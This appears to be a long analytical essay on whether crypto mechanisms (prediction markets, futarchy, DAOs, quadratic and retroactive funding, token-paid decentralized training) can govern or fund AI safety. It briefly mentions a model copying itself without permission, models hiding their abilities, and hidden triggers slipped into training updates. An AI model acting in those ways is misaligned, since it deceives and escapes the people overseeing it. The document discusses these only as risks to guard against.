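One remedy is to choose at random some of the time, so that any option might be adopted and any bet might be settled. With AI, this would mean occasionally releasing a model that traders thought unsafe, which voters might find hard to accept.

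Hanson expects manipulation to attract other traders, who can profit by betting against anyone pushing a price away from its true value. He and two colleagues tested this in a laboratory in 2006 and found that manipulators did not make prices less accurate. But the experiment used an ordinary market, in which every bet was settled. A market on an unreleased model might also have very few informed traders besides the developer's employees. Outsiders would expect to lose money to those employees and might stay away.

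Long waits reduce trading further. If a savings account pays 5 per cent a year, a trader who puts 62 cents into a share for two years must get back more than 68 cents to do better than the account. Traders may therefore not bother to correct errors of six cents, which is the whole difference between the two prices in the example. Paying interest on money held in the market would help.

Prices can also confuse correlation with causation. Suppose that the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, with these scores:

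| | Release now | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | 80 | 70 |
| The model is dangerous | 20 | 60 |
| Average | 50 | 65 |

Delay is better on average. Suppose the developer's managers have the final say, and traders expect them to release the model only if secret tests show that it is safe. Release shares would then pay out only if the model was safe, so they would cost 80 cents, while delay shares would cost 60. A regulator who ordered a release because of these prices would be making a mistake. The problem shrinks if the managers have to follow the prices and can trade on what they know, but few companies would give up the right to overrule a market.

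Prediction markets make their most serious error when a decision could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that a release has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise leads to a score of 80, while a delay leads to 75. If extinction counts as zero, the expected score for a release is 72, so delay is better. But traders who care only about money will ignore the risk of extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet afterwards. They will pay 80 cents for a release share, and the developer will release the model.

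Two people can get around this if the one who expects humanity to survive pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030. This arrangement relies on Caplan trusting Yudkowsky to repay him. An anonymous market would instead require the borrower to lock up collateral, which would leave the borrower with no extra money to spend before the expected disaster. It may be better to bet on survivable warning signs, such as a model copying itself without permission, and leave the question of extinction to experts and elected governments.

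### Futarchy in practice

Live experiments have dealt with much smaller matters. MetaDAO, a project on the Solana blockchain, has governed itself by futarchy since late 2023. For each proposal, traders bet on what the project's token would be worth if the proposal passed and if it failed. The proposal passes if the first price is higher than the second by a set margin. In early 2024, a bidder who wanted to buy tokens cheaply from the treasury tried to push his own proposal through by trading heavily in its favour. Other traders sold to him, and the proposal failed. This is only one case, but it went as Hanson would have predicted. It helped that anyone could look up the token's price at any time, but no such number exists for the safety of an AI model.

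Optimism ran a trial in 2025 with Butter, a company that builds futarchy software. Forecasters used play money to predict which projects would attract the most deposits if they received a grant, and Optimism compared their choices with those of its grants council. According to the preliminary findings, the forecasters' choices attracted more deposits in total than the council's, though this depended heavily on one large project. The forecasts were several times too high. The dollar value of deposits also moved with the price of ether, so growth after a grant did not show that the grant had caused it.

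Neither experiment provides much evidence about AI, but they suggest that a market can sometimes rank a few options usefully even when its numbers are badly wrong. Such a ranking would help somewhat in choosing between safety projects, but much less in deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

### Can incentives replace politics?

In *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance*, Nathan Schneider, who studies media and online communities at the University of Colorado, argues that a system built only from economic incentives has no place for politics, which he defines as public discussion of the common good. He thinks this discussion is essential and that better voting rules and markets would still leave it out.

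One of his examples is a bet on whether Joe Biden would win the 2020 presidential election. When the market's oracle could not settle the question, the dispute went to Kleros, a "court" on Ethereum whose jurors, like UMA's voters, earn money by agreeing with the majority. They correctly chose Biden. But they did not deliberate together, and their incentive to answer well was money, whereas a judge reminds courtroom jurors of their civic duty.

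Schneider makes three main criticisms. Voting by wealth lets the rich make rules that increase their wealth. Designing everything around rewards neglects other motives, such as duty and solidarity, on which most lasting institutions depend. Incentives also don't account for harm to outsiders, as when Bitcoin miners profit from using electricity while the environmental damage affects everyone. He would keep the incentives but have people with equal rights set the rules democratically, with markets operating inside those rules.

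The last criticism applies especially to AI. Holders of a token tied to a model's revenue would gain from an early release, but an accident might harm anyone in the world. Even a fair vote among holders would not give a say to people who don't hold the token.

Buterin replied to Schneider in September 2021. He accepted much of the argument and had himself complained about rule by wealth. But he said finance naturally emerges in a system that doesn't try to prevent collusion. If nobody can tell from a ledger whether a thousand accounts belong to one person or a thousand people, someone can buy up the votes it distributes, and a supposedly political process becomes a market. He wanted financial incentives to protect the underlying ledger, with institutions that relied less on finance built on top as tools for identity and secret voting improved.

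That is a good defence of paying validators, who may be anonymous and live anywhere. It is a weaker reason to govern an AI company by token. The company has a known address, and its country already has courts, regulators and a register of voters, which have serious faults but can tell one person from another.

### What a vote can enforce

On some blockchains, such as Tezos and Polkadot, a successful vote changes the software without anyone else's approval. Beanstalk's votes also took effect this way, which is why its treasury disappeared so quickly. Many other DAOs vote on a separate website called Snapshot and rely on a few trusted people to carry out the result.

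If token holders voted to make a developer's model more cautious, engineers would have to prepare new data, retrain the model and replace the old version on the company's private servers, and the company could refuse. Allen and colleagues call this the enforcement gap. *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (2024) also identifies AI models built outside a blockchain as a challenge for DAO governance. Some of Sharma's participants doubted that their votes would change anything. A contract could take a deposit from a company that ignored a vote, but only if the company had agreed to post the deposit and someone could prove what it had trained.

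Existing DAOs for decentralized AI have more limited powers. Holders of Bittensor's token vote on how its network distributes rewards, and other projects let members set technical parameters. A company could give the public more power by writing the result of a vote into its charter or a contract, which a court could enforce without tokens.

A DAO could also adopt a model whose weights are already public. Its members could vote on the principles, pay engineers to fine-tune the model, and have a smart contract release money only to hosts that run the approved version. Different communities could govern different versions, which Allen and colleagues see as an advantage when people disagree about values. But anyone who disliked the result could keep running the old weights, and a vote to withdraw a dangerous model would stop only the copies the DAO was paying for.

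## Can these mechanisms pay for AI safety work?

A DAO that wanted to fine-tune a safer model would need research that someone has to pay for. AI companies fund some of it because customers want reliable products. They have less reason to fund work that helps their rivals just as much, such as a test that detects whether a model is hiding its abilities. Suppose the test costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $3 million to each of ten companies. Its total value to them would be $30 million, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $7 million, so each waits for another to pay. Economists call the test a public good and the waiting free riding. Preventing a catastrophe also benefits people who aren't customers of any AI company, including people not yet born.

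Taxes and charity can pay for public goods, but officials and philanthropists may not know which projects deserve the money. Developers in the Ethereum community have spent years testing ways to identify those projects.

### The quadratic rule

The best-known method comes from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. People donate to the projects they value, and a sponsor adds a subsidy that depends mostly on how many people gave. If donor i gives cᵢ, the project receives

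F = (Σ√cᵢ)².

| Who gives | Donations | Project receives | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, $1 each | $100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| One person, $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| One person using 100 false accounts, $1 each | $100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

In the last case the sponsor has simply given $9,900 to a fraudster, if the project is the fraudster's own.

The reason for the square roots lies in how donors decide when to stop giving. With ordinary donations, one more dollar adds one dollar to the project, so a selfish donor stops when that dollar would be worth only a dollar to her. If 100 people benefit equally, the dollar would still be worth $100 to the group, and the project ends up far too small. Under the quadratic rule, her next dollar adds about Σ√cⱼ/√cᵢ dollars, which is $100 if all 100 people give the same amount. Writing Vᵢ′(F) for what an extra dollar in the project is worth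 to her, she stops when

Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/Σ√cⱼ.

The fractions on the right sum to 1 across all donors. The project therefore grows to its ideal size, where the last dollar spent on it brings everyone a combined benefit of one dollar.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- Each donor is one identifiable person who acts alone and considers only their own benefit.
- Donors know what the project is worth to them and what others are giving.
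- Each extra dollar helps a project less than the one before, and no project changes the value of another.
- A dollar of benefit counts the same whoever receives it.
- The sponsor can pay any subsidy, and donors ignore the taxes that may finance it.

AI safety research is hard to fund through most of these mechanisms. Few donors can judge whether a paper on the inner workings of language models is valuable, and future generations can't donate. Some safety work also helps companies build more capable models, which could harm people who gave nothing. Buterin and colleagues consider letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Funding would then reflect such harm, and ordinary users could punish suspected fraud, but people could also use the option against any research they disliked.

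The subsidy is a problem even for an honest round. If 10,000 people gave $1 each, the project would be due $100 million. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) starts from this difficulty, that the matching money required grows with the square of the number of donors while the pool is limited. Buterin and colleagues suggest mixing the rule with ordinary donations:

F = α(Σ√cᵢ)² + (1 − α)Σcᵢ.

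The sponsor lowers α until the total fits the budget. Most real rounds instead divide a fixed pool in proportion to the subsidy each project would have earned, so a fraudster takes money from the other projects.

### False donors and cooperative ones

Buterin and colleagues call fraud and collusion the rule's central weaknesses. In their example, α is 0.1 and one person uses 20 accounts to give x dollars each to her own project, so she pays 20x and gets back 40x. They conclude that fraud is profitable only with more than 1/α accounts, which here means more than ten. This seems too optimistic, because their formula also returns 90 per cent of her donations, another 18x. With k accounts her profit is αk(k − 1)x, which is positive even with two accounts. A smaller α reduces this profit but doesn't eliminate it.

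They are more hopeful about collusion. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a project that secretly shares its money among them. Counting only the quadratic part, the project receives $1 million, or $10,000 for each member. A member who gives nothing reduces everyone's share to $9,801 but saves $1,000, leaving them $801 better off. If everyone reasons this way, nobody contributes and the collusion fails. On a blockchain, however, the members can see who has paid, and a smart contract could pay only those who did.

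Gitcoin has the longest experience with these problems. It held its first quadratic round in early 2019, when the Ethereum Foundation provided $25,000 and 200 donors added $13,000. Larger pools later attracted people with many accounts, and projects that encouraged their supporters to game the formula. Gitcoin responded with software to flag suspicious patterns, and with Gitcoin Passport, which scored each account on evidence that a real person owned it. Nobody knows exactly how much fraud these measures stopped, because a fake account that escapes detection is counted as a real donor.

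They also excluded honest people. A man who had raised money for developers on another blockchain recalled, in a reply to *gtc retrospective* (2026) by Gitcoin's co-founder Kevin Owocki, that the matching algorithms did not recognize his donors very well because few of them were regular Ethereum users. A round for AI safety could have the same problem because many of its donors would have no blockchain history.

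Another defence changes the formula. The subsidy can be written as a sum over pairs of donors,

(Σ√cᵢ)² − Σcᵢ = 2Σ√(cᵢcⱼ),

where the sum on the right counts each pair once. In 2019 Buterin proposed reducing a pair's subsidy the more the two donors support the same projects. If s is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects they share, the sponsor multiplies their subsidy by M/(M + s), so no pair can ever draw more than 2M. With M set at $1, the 100 false accounts in the table would collect $4,950 instead of $9,900. If the fraudster gave $100 from each account, the subsidy would be about $9,800 instead of $990,000. The limit makes large thefts much harder but still leaves small ones profitable, and it penalizes real friends who like the same projects.

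A simpler defence is to limit how much of the pool each project can receive. *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* reports that Gitcoin's twelfth round set this limit at 2.5 per cent. Ten of 758 projects reached it, so $414,000 went to the other 748. These figures are rough and date from before Gitcoin removed suspected fraud. The history's author also drafted it with an AI model and asked readers to correct it. A limit per project reduces the reward for faking support for one project, but a fraudster can respond by registering several.

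### What became of Gitcoin

Owocki says Gitcoin directed $72 million to open-source software and other public goods over its first 15 rounds. *Funding What Matters in the Age of AI* (Gitcoin, 2026) gives a more conservative total of over $60 million for the grants programme alone. Either total shows that quadratic funding can operate for years despite the fraud.

In May 2025 Gitcoin shut down the software and the unit that ran rounds for other organizations, because their costs exceeded their revenue. In early 2026, *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026) proposed ending the grants programme in its existing form and paying for d/acc projects through smaller campaigns. One reader calculated that the planned matching funds totalled $150,000, which seemed low compared with more than $1 million for operations.

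By July the plan had changed again, and Gitcoin now intends to build a local platform for professionals who have lost their jobs to AI, with quadratic funding as one of its tools. It described its funding request for the second half of 2026 as "a $1M bet on our new direction". Owocki has also suggested a quadratic funding round for people worried about AI replacing workers. These plans concern the social effects of AI and would fund little research on keeping models under control.

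Gitcoin's matching pool held $10.2 million on 23 July 2026, down from almost $24 million in December 2024, when over 97 per cent of it was in cryptocurrencies. Part of the drop came from paying grants. Gitcoin is trying to spend only the interest on some of the money, starting with $1 million that a partner has matched, for a total of $2 million. At the 4.5 per cent return Gitcoin assumes, this would earn $90,000 a year, which might not pay for one AI researcher.

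Owocki writes that public goods funding as a whole is "on life support", partly because investors moved their money to AI. But other organizations still use the method. The Tor Project, which makes software for private browsing, held a quadratic round that closed in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Tor Project proved a crowd of small givers can bankroll internet freedom*, 580 donors gave about $27,000 and so helped decide how to divide $174,536 among ten projects. A browser for iPhones received about $111,000, nearly two thirds of the total. The Tor Project acknowledged that well-known projects had an advantage. Running the campaign took 15 per cent of the funds.

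That outcome fits a complaint Buterin repeats in *d/acc*, that quadratic funding quickly becomes a popularity contest. Projects have to spend time campaigning, and the public overlooks software that works in the background. Technical safety research would probably suffer in the same way, while groups with frightening videos or famous supporters would do well.

### Paying after the work has succeeded

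Agreeing on which work was useful is often easier than predicting which work will be. In 2021 Buterin and the team behind Optimism proposed retroactive funding, in which a sponsor promises to reward valuable work once people have seen its results.

Researchers still need money to live on in the meantime. An impact certificate lets them sell the future reward in advance. Suppose a researcher needs $100,000 to build a tool for testing models, and an investor gives her the money in return for the certificate. The tool has a one in four chance of becoming widely used, and if it does, a foundation will buy the certificate for $600,000. The investor can therefore expect $150,000 on average. The foundation pays nothing for failures and doesn't have to choose among unproven researchers, since investors with their own money at risk do that. In 2015, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Katja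 Grace ran a small experiment in buying such certificates.

Optimism has run the largest test of retroactive funding, though its version has no investors. Its first round, in 2021, paid $1 million. For the third, which ended in January 2024, it set aside 30 million of its own tokens, worth about $100 million at the time. More than 600 projects were considered by 146 voters, called "badgeholders", whom the community had selected for their knowledge or standing. Each badgeholder proposed amounts for the projects they chose to assess, and a project that enough badgeholders had assessed received an award based on the median of those amounts. 501 projects received funding.

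No voter could study 600 projects carefully. Limiting the vote to a small group makes mass popularity less important, but Buterin notes in *d/acc* that it gives more weight to close personal ties with the badgeholders. In the next round, Optimism asked badgeholders to vote on which measures of success to use, such as the number of users, then calculated the awards with a formula. This saved a lot of work, but it based the awards on what could be counted from ledger records.

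The value of an award also depended on the token's price. If a project kept its tokens until the spring of 2025, when the price had fallen to around 70 cents, they were worth about a fifth of their value when awarded.

*Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, says that Gitcoin, Optimism and Octant, a similar programme, have together given away over $150 million. It describes how to measure what the money achieved and use the results in later decisions as an open question. Ethereum software at least leaves traces such as downloads and transactions. An AI testing tool might leave similar traces, but if safety research prevented a disaster, people might never know that the disaster would have happened.

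### When investors don't pay for the harm

A more serious flaw is that investors in certificates profit if a project succeeds but lose at most what they paid if it causes a catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author who writes as Ofer described this problem in 2022.

Suppose a project costs $1 million and has an even chance of doing $10 million of good or $30 million of harm. On average, it does $10 million of harm before counting its cost. One such project might be publishing a dangerous model so that outside researchers can study it. If a foundation will pay $5 million after a success, an investor can expect $2.5 million on average and will fund the project. The investors who worry least about the harm will also usually offer the most, so the market tends to select the wrong investors.

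One reply is that the foundation should pay only what the project was worth in expectation when it began. In this example it would pay nothing, even after a success, and investors who foresaw that would not fund the project. The rule is right in principle but hard to follow, because people tend to regard a risk as small once it has passed, and the investor has an incentive to encourage that view. The rule also fails if even one rich buyer ignores it, since investors need only one.

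Another reply is to make investors lock up a deposit that they would lose if the project caused harm. Without a deposit, the investor expects to make $1.5 million, so a deposit of just over $3 million would make this project unprofitable. As with an AI developer's deposit, though, investors would ignore any damage beyond the deposit, which here is about a tenth of the $30 million. They would also lose nothing from harm that appeared after they had recovered the deposit.

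A panel could instead approve projects before anyone sells certificates in them. The results would be about as good as the panel's judgement, but then the foundation might as well ask the panel to award grants.

Shareholders in ordinary start-ups also have this protection, as defenders can point out, but that is hardly a reason to extend it to charity. A grantmaker who expects a project to do harm can refuse to fund it and lose nothing. Certificates seem reasonable for work that is unlikely to hurt anyone, such as teaching materials or better datasets for testing models, but unwise for work that could do serious harm.

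### Deep funding

Buterin's latest idea, deep funding, is meant to reward the obscure projects that popular ones depend on. Its designers start by mapping which software uses which. If a program receives $100,000 and 60 per cent of its value is its own, it keeps $60,000 and passes the other $40,000 to the software it relies on. A library that contributed a quarter of the value that came from other software receives $10,000, and may pass some of it on to the software it uses.

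Somebody has to set thousands of these percentages. In *d/acc* Buterin argues that people are bad at judging absolute value, and cites a study in which they would pay roughly $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Jurors in deep funding therefore compare two projects at a time, judging which contributed more to a third and how many times more. Each juror makes only a few comparisons, and anyone can enter an AI model that fills in all the percentages. The final percentages come from the combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers.

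The first trial covered Ethereum's own software. Gitcoin's *deep funding* puts Buterin's initial sponsorship at $250,000. *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment* invited people to submit models. It described a map of about 4,300 pieces of software and a jury of 50 to 70 people.

*deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examines 611 comparisons that 51 jurors made between December 2024 and March 2025. When exactly two jurors compared the same pair, they agreed on the winner 63 per cent of the time for Ethereum's main projects and 89 per cent of the time for the much more varied software those projects depend on. The author, who volunteered on the project and had long favoured the method, considers it ready for wider use.

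The lower figure represents about 38 agreements in 60 pairs, only about eight more than coin tosses would produce on average. The higher figure comes from only 28 pairs, many of which were probably easy. Jurors who thought longer did not give noticeably different answers on the main projects. Quick judgements may be good enough, or extra thought may not make up for missing knowledge.

*Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer of a later voting tool, is more critical of the trial. It reports that jurors disagreed 40 per cent of the time about which project should rank higher. They also exaggerated the differences between projects. The typical juror said one project was five times as valuable as the other, but the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8.

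A single extreme answer could move a lot of money. One juror rated Solidity, the main language for writing Ethereum's smart contracts, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a program for editing them. Solidity ended up with about a quarter of all the funding. The scoring rule that Buterin published helps to explain this. If a juror says that B is m times as valuable as A, a model that gives them weights w_B and w_A is charged an error of

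(ln w_B − ln w_A − ln m)².

If a model rates the two equally, a juror's answer of 5 adds about 2.6 to the model's error, and an answer of 999 adds about 48. The extreme answer therefore counts about 18 times as much, although the juror may have meant only "a great deal more".

The new tool gave jurors AI-written summaries of each project, which they liked, and showed them an AI model's recommended answer. About 50 people logged in over three months and roughly 20 finished. Most of the useful answers came from personal requests or from sitting down with a software maintainer. The developer concluded that motivation was a bigger obstacle than design and suggested requiring projects to take part before they could receive money. That would bring in people who know the software well, but also people with a financial interest in the result.

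Another problem is that if jurors follow the AI recommendations, an AI model that resembles the recommending model will score well whether or not either is right. The jury is then no longer an independent check, which was its main purpose.

It is also unclear how much a high score proves. One entrant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* had nine language models make 612 comparisons, roughly as many as the human jury had made, and found that the models predicted the jurors' answers quite well. Another, duemelin, did well by fitting the contest's data and scoring formula, without collecting any information about the projects. In his notes *Deep Funding*, David Gasquez calls for a falsifiable test of whether the method is better than the alternatives, and asks why the jury's comparisons shouldn't determine the payments directly. According to *Deep Funding*, the organizers have since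 started to replace the contest with a prediction market in which traders bet on the weights the jury will choose.

These mechanisms would be harder to apply to AI safety than to Ethereum. A computer can list the libraries a program uses, but a paper's references don't show which earlier ideas mattered to it. Qualified jurors would also be scarce, and many would be judging their colleagues.

### Fortunes made in crypto

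People who became rich from crypto have already paid for a great deal of AI safety work by giving some of the money away through ordinary grants, which are much simpler than quadratic funding or impact certificates.

The largest gift came about partly by accident. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, sent Buterin half of all the coins as a publicity stunt. That May he gave a large share of them to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The institute recorded the gift at about $665 million, more than sixty times the $10 million Elon Musk gave it in 2015. Part of the money paid for research grants and AI safety fellowships named after Buterin.

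The value of the gift depended on selling the coins before the price collapsed. Buterin gave another large share, worth over $1 billion on paper, to a fund for Covid relief in India, and the price fell by more than a third within a day. Donors have little power over how a recipient uses such a sum once they have given it. Speculation in a joke currency gave the institute far more money than it would otherwise have had. The gift had a lasting effect on the wider debate, since the institute also campaigns for regulation and organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

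Jaan Tallinn made his first fortune from Skype and later invested in both AI and cryptocurrencies. For several years up to 2024, he promised to give each year at least 20,000 times that year's lowest dollar price of ether. The minimum rose from $23.8 million in 2023 to $42 million in 2024 for reasons unrelated to research. Using the lowest price protected him from promising more than he could afford, and he gave more than the minimum anyway, about $51 million in 2024. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where several advisers recommend how to divide the money, but he chooses whether to fund their recommendations. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, so some of the groups that scrutinize AI companies depend on a donor who owns part of one.

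The FTX Future Fund was the most damaging case. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX, launched it with colleagues in February 2022, and it planned to spend at least $100 million that year. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. That month it also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI, which suggests how influential one donor's opinions had become.

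In November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX and discovered that much of it was gone. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees had already hired people or left other jobs. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Grantees that had already received their money could also lose it. American bankruptcy law can allow a failed company's administrators to recover payments from the previous two years, even from an honest recipient, if the company received nothing of similar value in return, as with a gift to charity. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruism organizations, agreed to return the nearly $27 million it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's administrators also investigated $6.5 million that the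 company had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

A fall in a token's price would have made the Future Fund smaller, but because of the fraud, grantees could not be sure of keeping even the money it had already paid them. They could have limited the damage by keeping reserves and having several donors. This was difficult in 2022, when the new fund was giving much more than most other donors in the field.

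### Rounds for AI safety

No one appears to have run a large quadratic or retroactive funding round devoted to AI safety research. The closest examples come from Manifund, a non-profit website for funding charitable projects. In 2023 it let entrants in an AI essay contest sell shares in any prize they might win. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran the contest and offered $225,000 in prizes. In 2024 Manifund held a $200,000 round for projects in the effective altruism community, only some of which concerned AI. Participants received half of the money to donate as they wished, and a quadratic formula divided the rest based on their donations.

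| Source of money | Year | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute | 2021 | about $665 million when recorded | direct gift |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | about $160 million committed, not all paid | ordinary grants |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | about $51 million | ordinary grants |
| Open Philanthropy's call for technical AI safety research | 2025 | about $40 million planned | ordinary grants |
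| Manifund's AI essay shares | 2023 | up to $225,000 in prizes | investors share prizes |
| Manifund's community round | 2024 | $200,000 | partly quadratic |

The first three donors also supported causes other than AI safety, so the table exaggerates the difference somewhat. Even so, Open Philanthropy's call alone was 200 times the size of Manifund's community round. A foundation of that size can employ specialists to read proposals, so it has little need for the opinions of thousands of small donors. Quadratic funding would be more useful to a sponsor that lacked expertise, or to one that wanted to avoid choosing sides, such as a government funding local projects on the effects of AI.

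## Do crypto-funded training networks make AI harder to regulate?

Tokens can fund computers as well as research. A project can issue its own token to anyone who contributes hardware, which Ballandies and colleagues describe as an efficient way to crowd-fund equipment. Since 2024, a few networks have used this method to train language models on strangers' computers. Most rules for advanced AI are designed for companies that train models in large data centres, so a network without an owner could leave a government with nobody to regulate.

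### Training one model on strangers' machines

Training a model means making a long series of small changes to its weights. In a data centre, thousands of processors each work out a change from their own share of the text, then average their results over very fast cables before the next step. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years.

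The main remedy is for participants to average their changes to the model less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains a full copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps before they all average their changes. The method becomes less efficient as more participants join. With eight participants instead of one, a run needs about 1.5 times as much computation for the same result, and Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much.

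Participants also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain how this worked in a run that trained a model with 72 billion parameters. After 30 steps, a participant calculates Δ, the difference between its weights before and after. It adds 95 per cent of e, the part of earlier updates that it held back, and sends a compressed version:

sent = compress(Δ + 0.95e)

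Whatever the compression leaves out becomes the new e, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually included. The compression keeps the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, rounds each to 2 bits, and uses another 12 bits to record its position. Each kept value therefore takes 14 bits and replaces 64 values of 32 bits each, or 2,048 bits. This shrinks the update about 146 times, from 288 GB to about 2 GB.

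Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication. Participants uploaded their updates to Cloudflare, an ordinary cloud company. A validator, a participant that scores the others' work, chose up to 20 updates, and everyone downloaded and averaged them. Lidin and colleagues say this took 70 seconds with download speeds of no more than 500 megabits per second. But given the size of the updates, downloading 19 of them at that speed would take ten minutes. The limit may have applied to each of a participant's eight processors, in which case the connections were much faster than those in most homes.

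Another approach splits the model itself. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Pluralis Research that divides a model into seven consecutive parts and gives each volunteer one. A gaming computer can then take part, because it doesn't need enough memory for the whole model.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and learning from its successes, is even easier to spread across many machines. Volunteers' machines only have to generate attempts, and a smaller group of machines uses those attempts to update the model. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing open model with 32 billion parameters.

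### Which networks pay in tokens

Bittensor, the network on which Covenant-72B ran, pays in its own token, TAO. It consists of 128 "subnets", each with its own task and reward rules. According to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, the network halved its daily issue of new tokens from 7,200 to 3,600 in December 2025. At the $294 TAO reached in April 2026, this comes to about $1.1 million a day. A subnet's share of the new tokens depends on how much money investors are putting into it, and it receives nothing if they withdraw more than they put in.

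Other well-known networks rely on tokens less or not at all. Prime Intellect does not appear to have a token. It sells hosted training and computing power, and it trained its later model INTELLECT-3 centrally. Pluralis also seems to have paid no tokens for its largest run. It ranked volunteers on a public website and hopes that contributors will collectively own the future models they help build. Nous Research's Psyche network coordinates training through the Solana blockchain, but it admitted only approved participants to its largest run.

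Tokens are a way for the organizers of decentralized training to pay people they have not vetted, who have a reason to cheat. The training itself does not technically require tokens.

### How people game the scores

In 2024, participants in Bittensor's Subnet 9 each trained a whole model alone, and the entire reward went to whoever trained the best one. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) reports that this "winner-takes-all" rule encouraged people to hoard their models. Sharing an improvement would have helped a rival win. In the subnet's new design, participants train different layers of one model and are paid in proportion to the work they do. They no longer have that reason to hoard, but they now have a reason to exaggerate how much work they did.

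Copying is another easy way to collect a reward. In Covenant-72B, the validator assigned each participant its own portion of the training text. It scored an update by measuring how much the update improved the model's predictions on small samples of the participant's assigned text and of other text. A copied update would usually improve predictions more on the other text and receive a negative score. A participant who mixed a little honest work into a copied update might still pass.

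The validator also checked that each participant's model was in sync with the others, and it scaled the updates so that nobody could dominate the average by sending a very large one. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but the network used updates from only 16.9 of them. The limit of 20 per round explains some of the difference. The rest suggests that the checks rejected work fairly often, although Lidin and colleagues don't say how much of the rejected work was dishonest.

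Validators can cheat too. Some on Bittensor copied other validators' scores instead of testing anything, so the network introduced a way to keep new scores secret until they were out of date. Collusion would be more serious, since a validator could give high scores to machines that its owner secretly controls. Comparing several validators' scores helps only if most of the validators are honest. There seem to be no documented cases of such collusion in a training run, but this is only mildly reassuring because successful collusion would look like agreement.

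Participants may also train only to score well on the test. Allen and colleagues note that Subnet 9's white paper reported only perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, whereas researchers normally use a range of tests. Covenant-72B's validator chose its samples at random, so participants could not prepare for particular passages. But a score based on ordinary text would not detect a hidden trigger planted in the update being scored.

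Investors can also misjudge whole subnets. In MPost's *Decentralized AI In Action*, Mark Basa, who runs a website that tracks Bittensor's subnets, says some have received millions in tokens and built very little. He is otherwise enthusiastic about the network, which makes his criticism more credible.

### How large the runs are

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment, three times as many as running the model takes. The table uses this rule to estimate the computation in the largest training runs with published details.

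| Run | Parameters | Word fragments | Operations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 at once, approved in advance |
| Consilience, first run (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | approved in advance, number not given |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | at least 70 in total, open to anyone |
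| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines in total, open to anyone who passed the admission checks |

0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a model with 107 billion parameters, which it says it trained in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile. But the company compares the model with Covenant-72B only by parameter count, and training a large model takes little computation if it is trained on little text. The company has begun retraining the model in public, which should make the claim easier to check.

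Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's model. It used about half as much training text, though the two developers used different data and methods. Consilience scored 24.2 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing at random among four answers.

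Epoch estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the training of leading models such as Grok 4. It put the speed of Templar, the network that was training Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. The figures in Lidin and colleagues' report imply a much lower speed. Twenty participants together processed about 236 million word fragments in a 21-minute round, which takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that speed, Templar would be nearly 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

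### Whether the networks will catch up

According to Epoch, the computation used in decentralized training runs grew about 20-fold a year from 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

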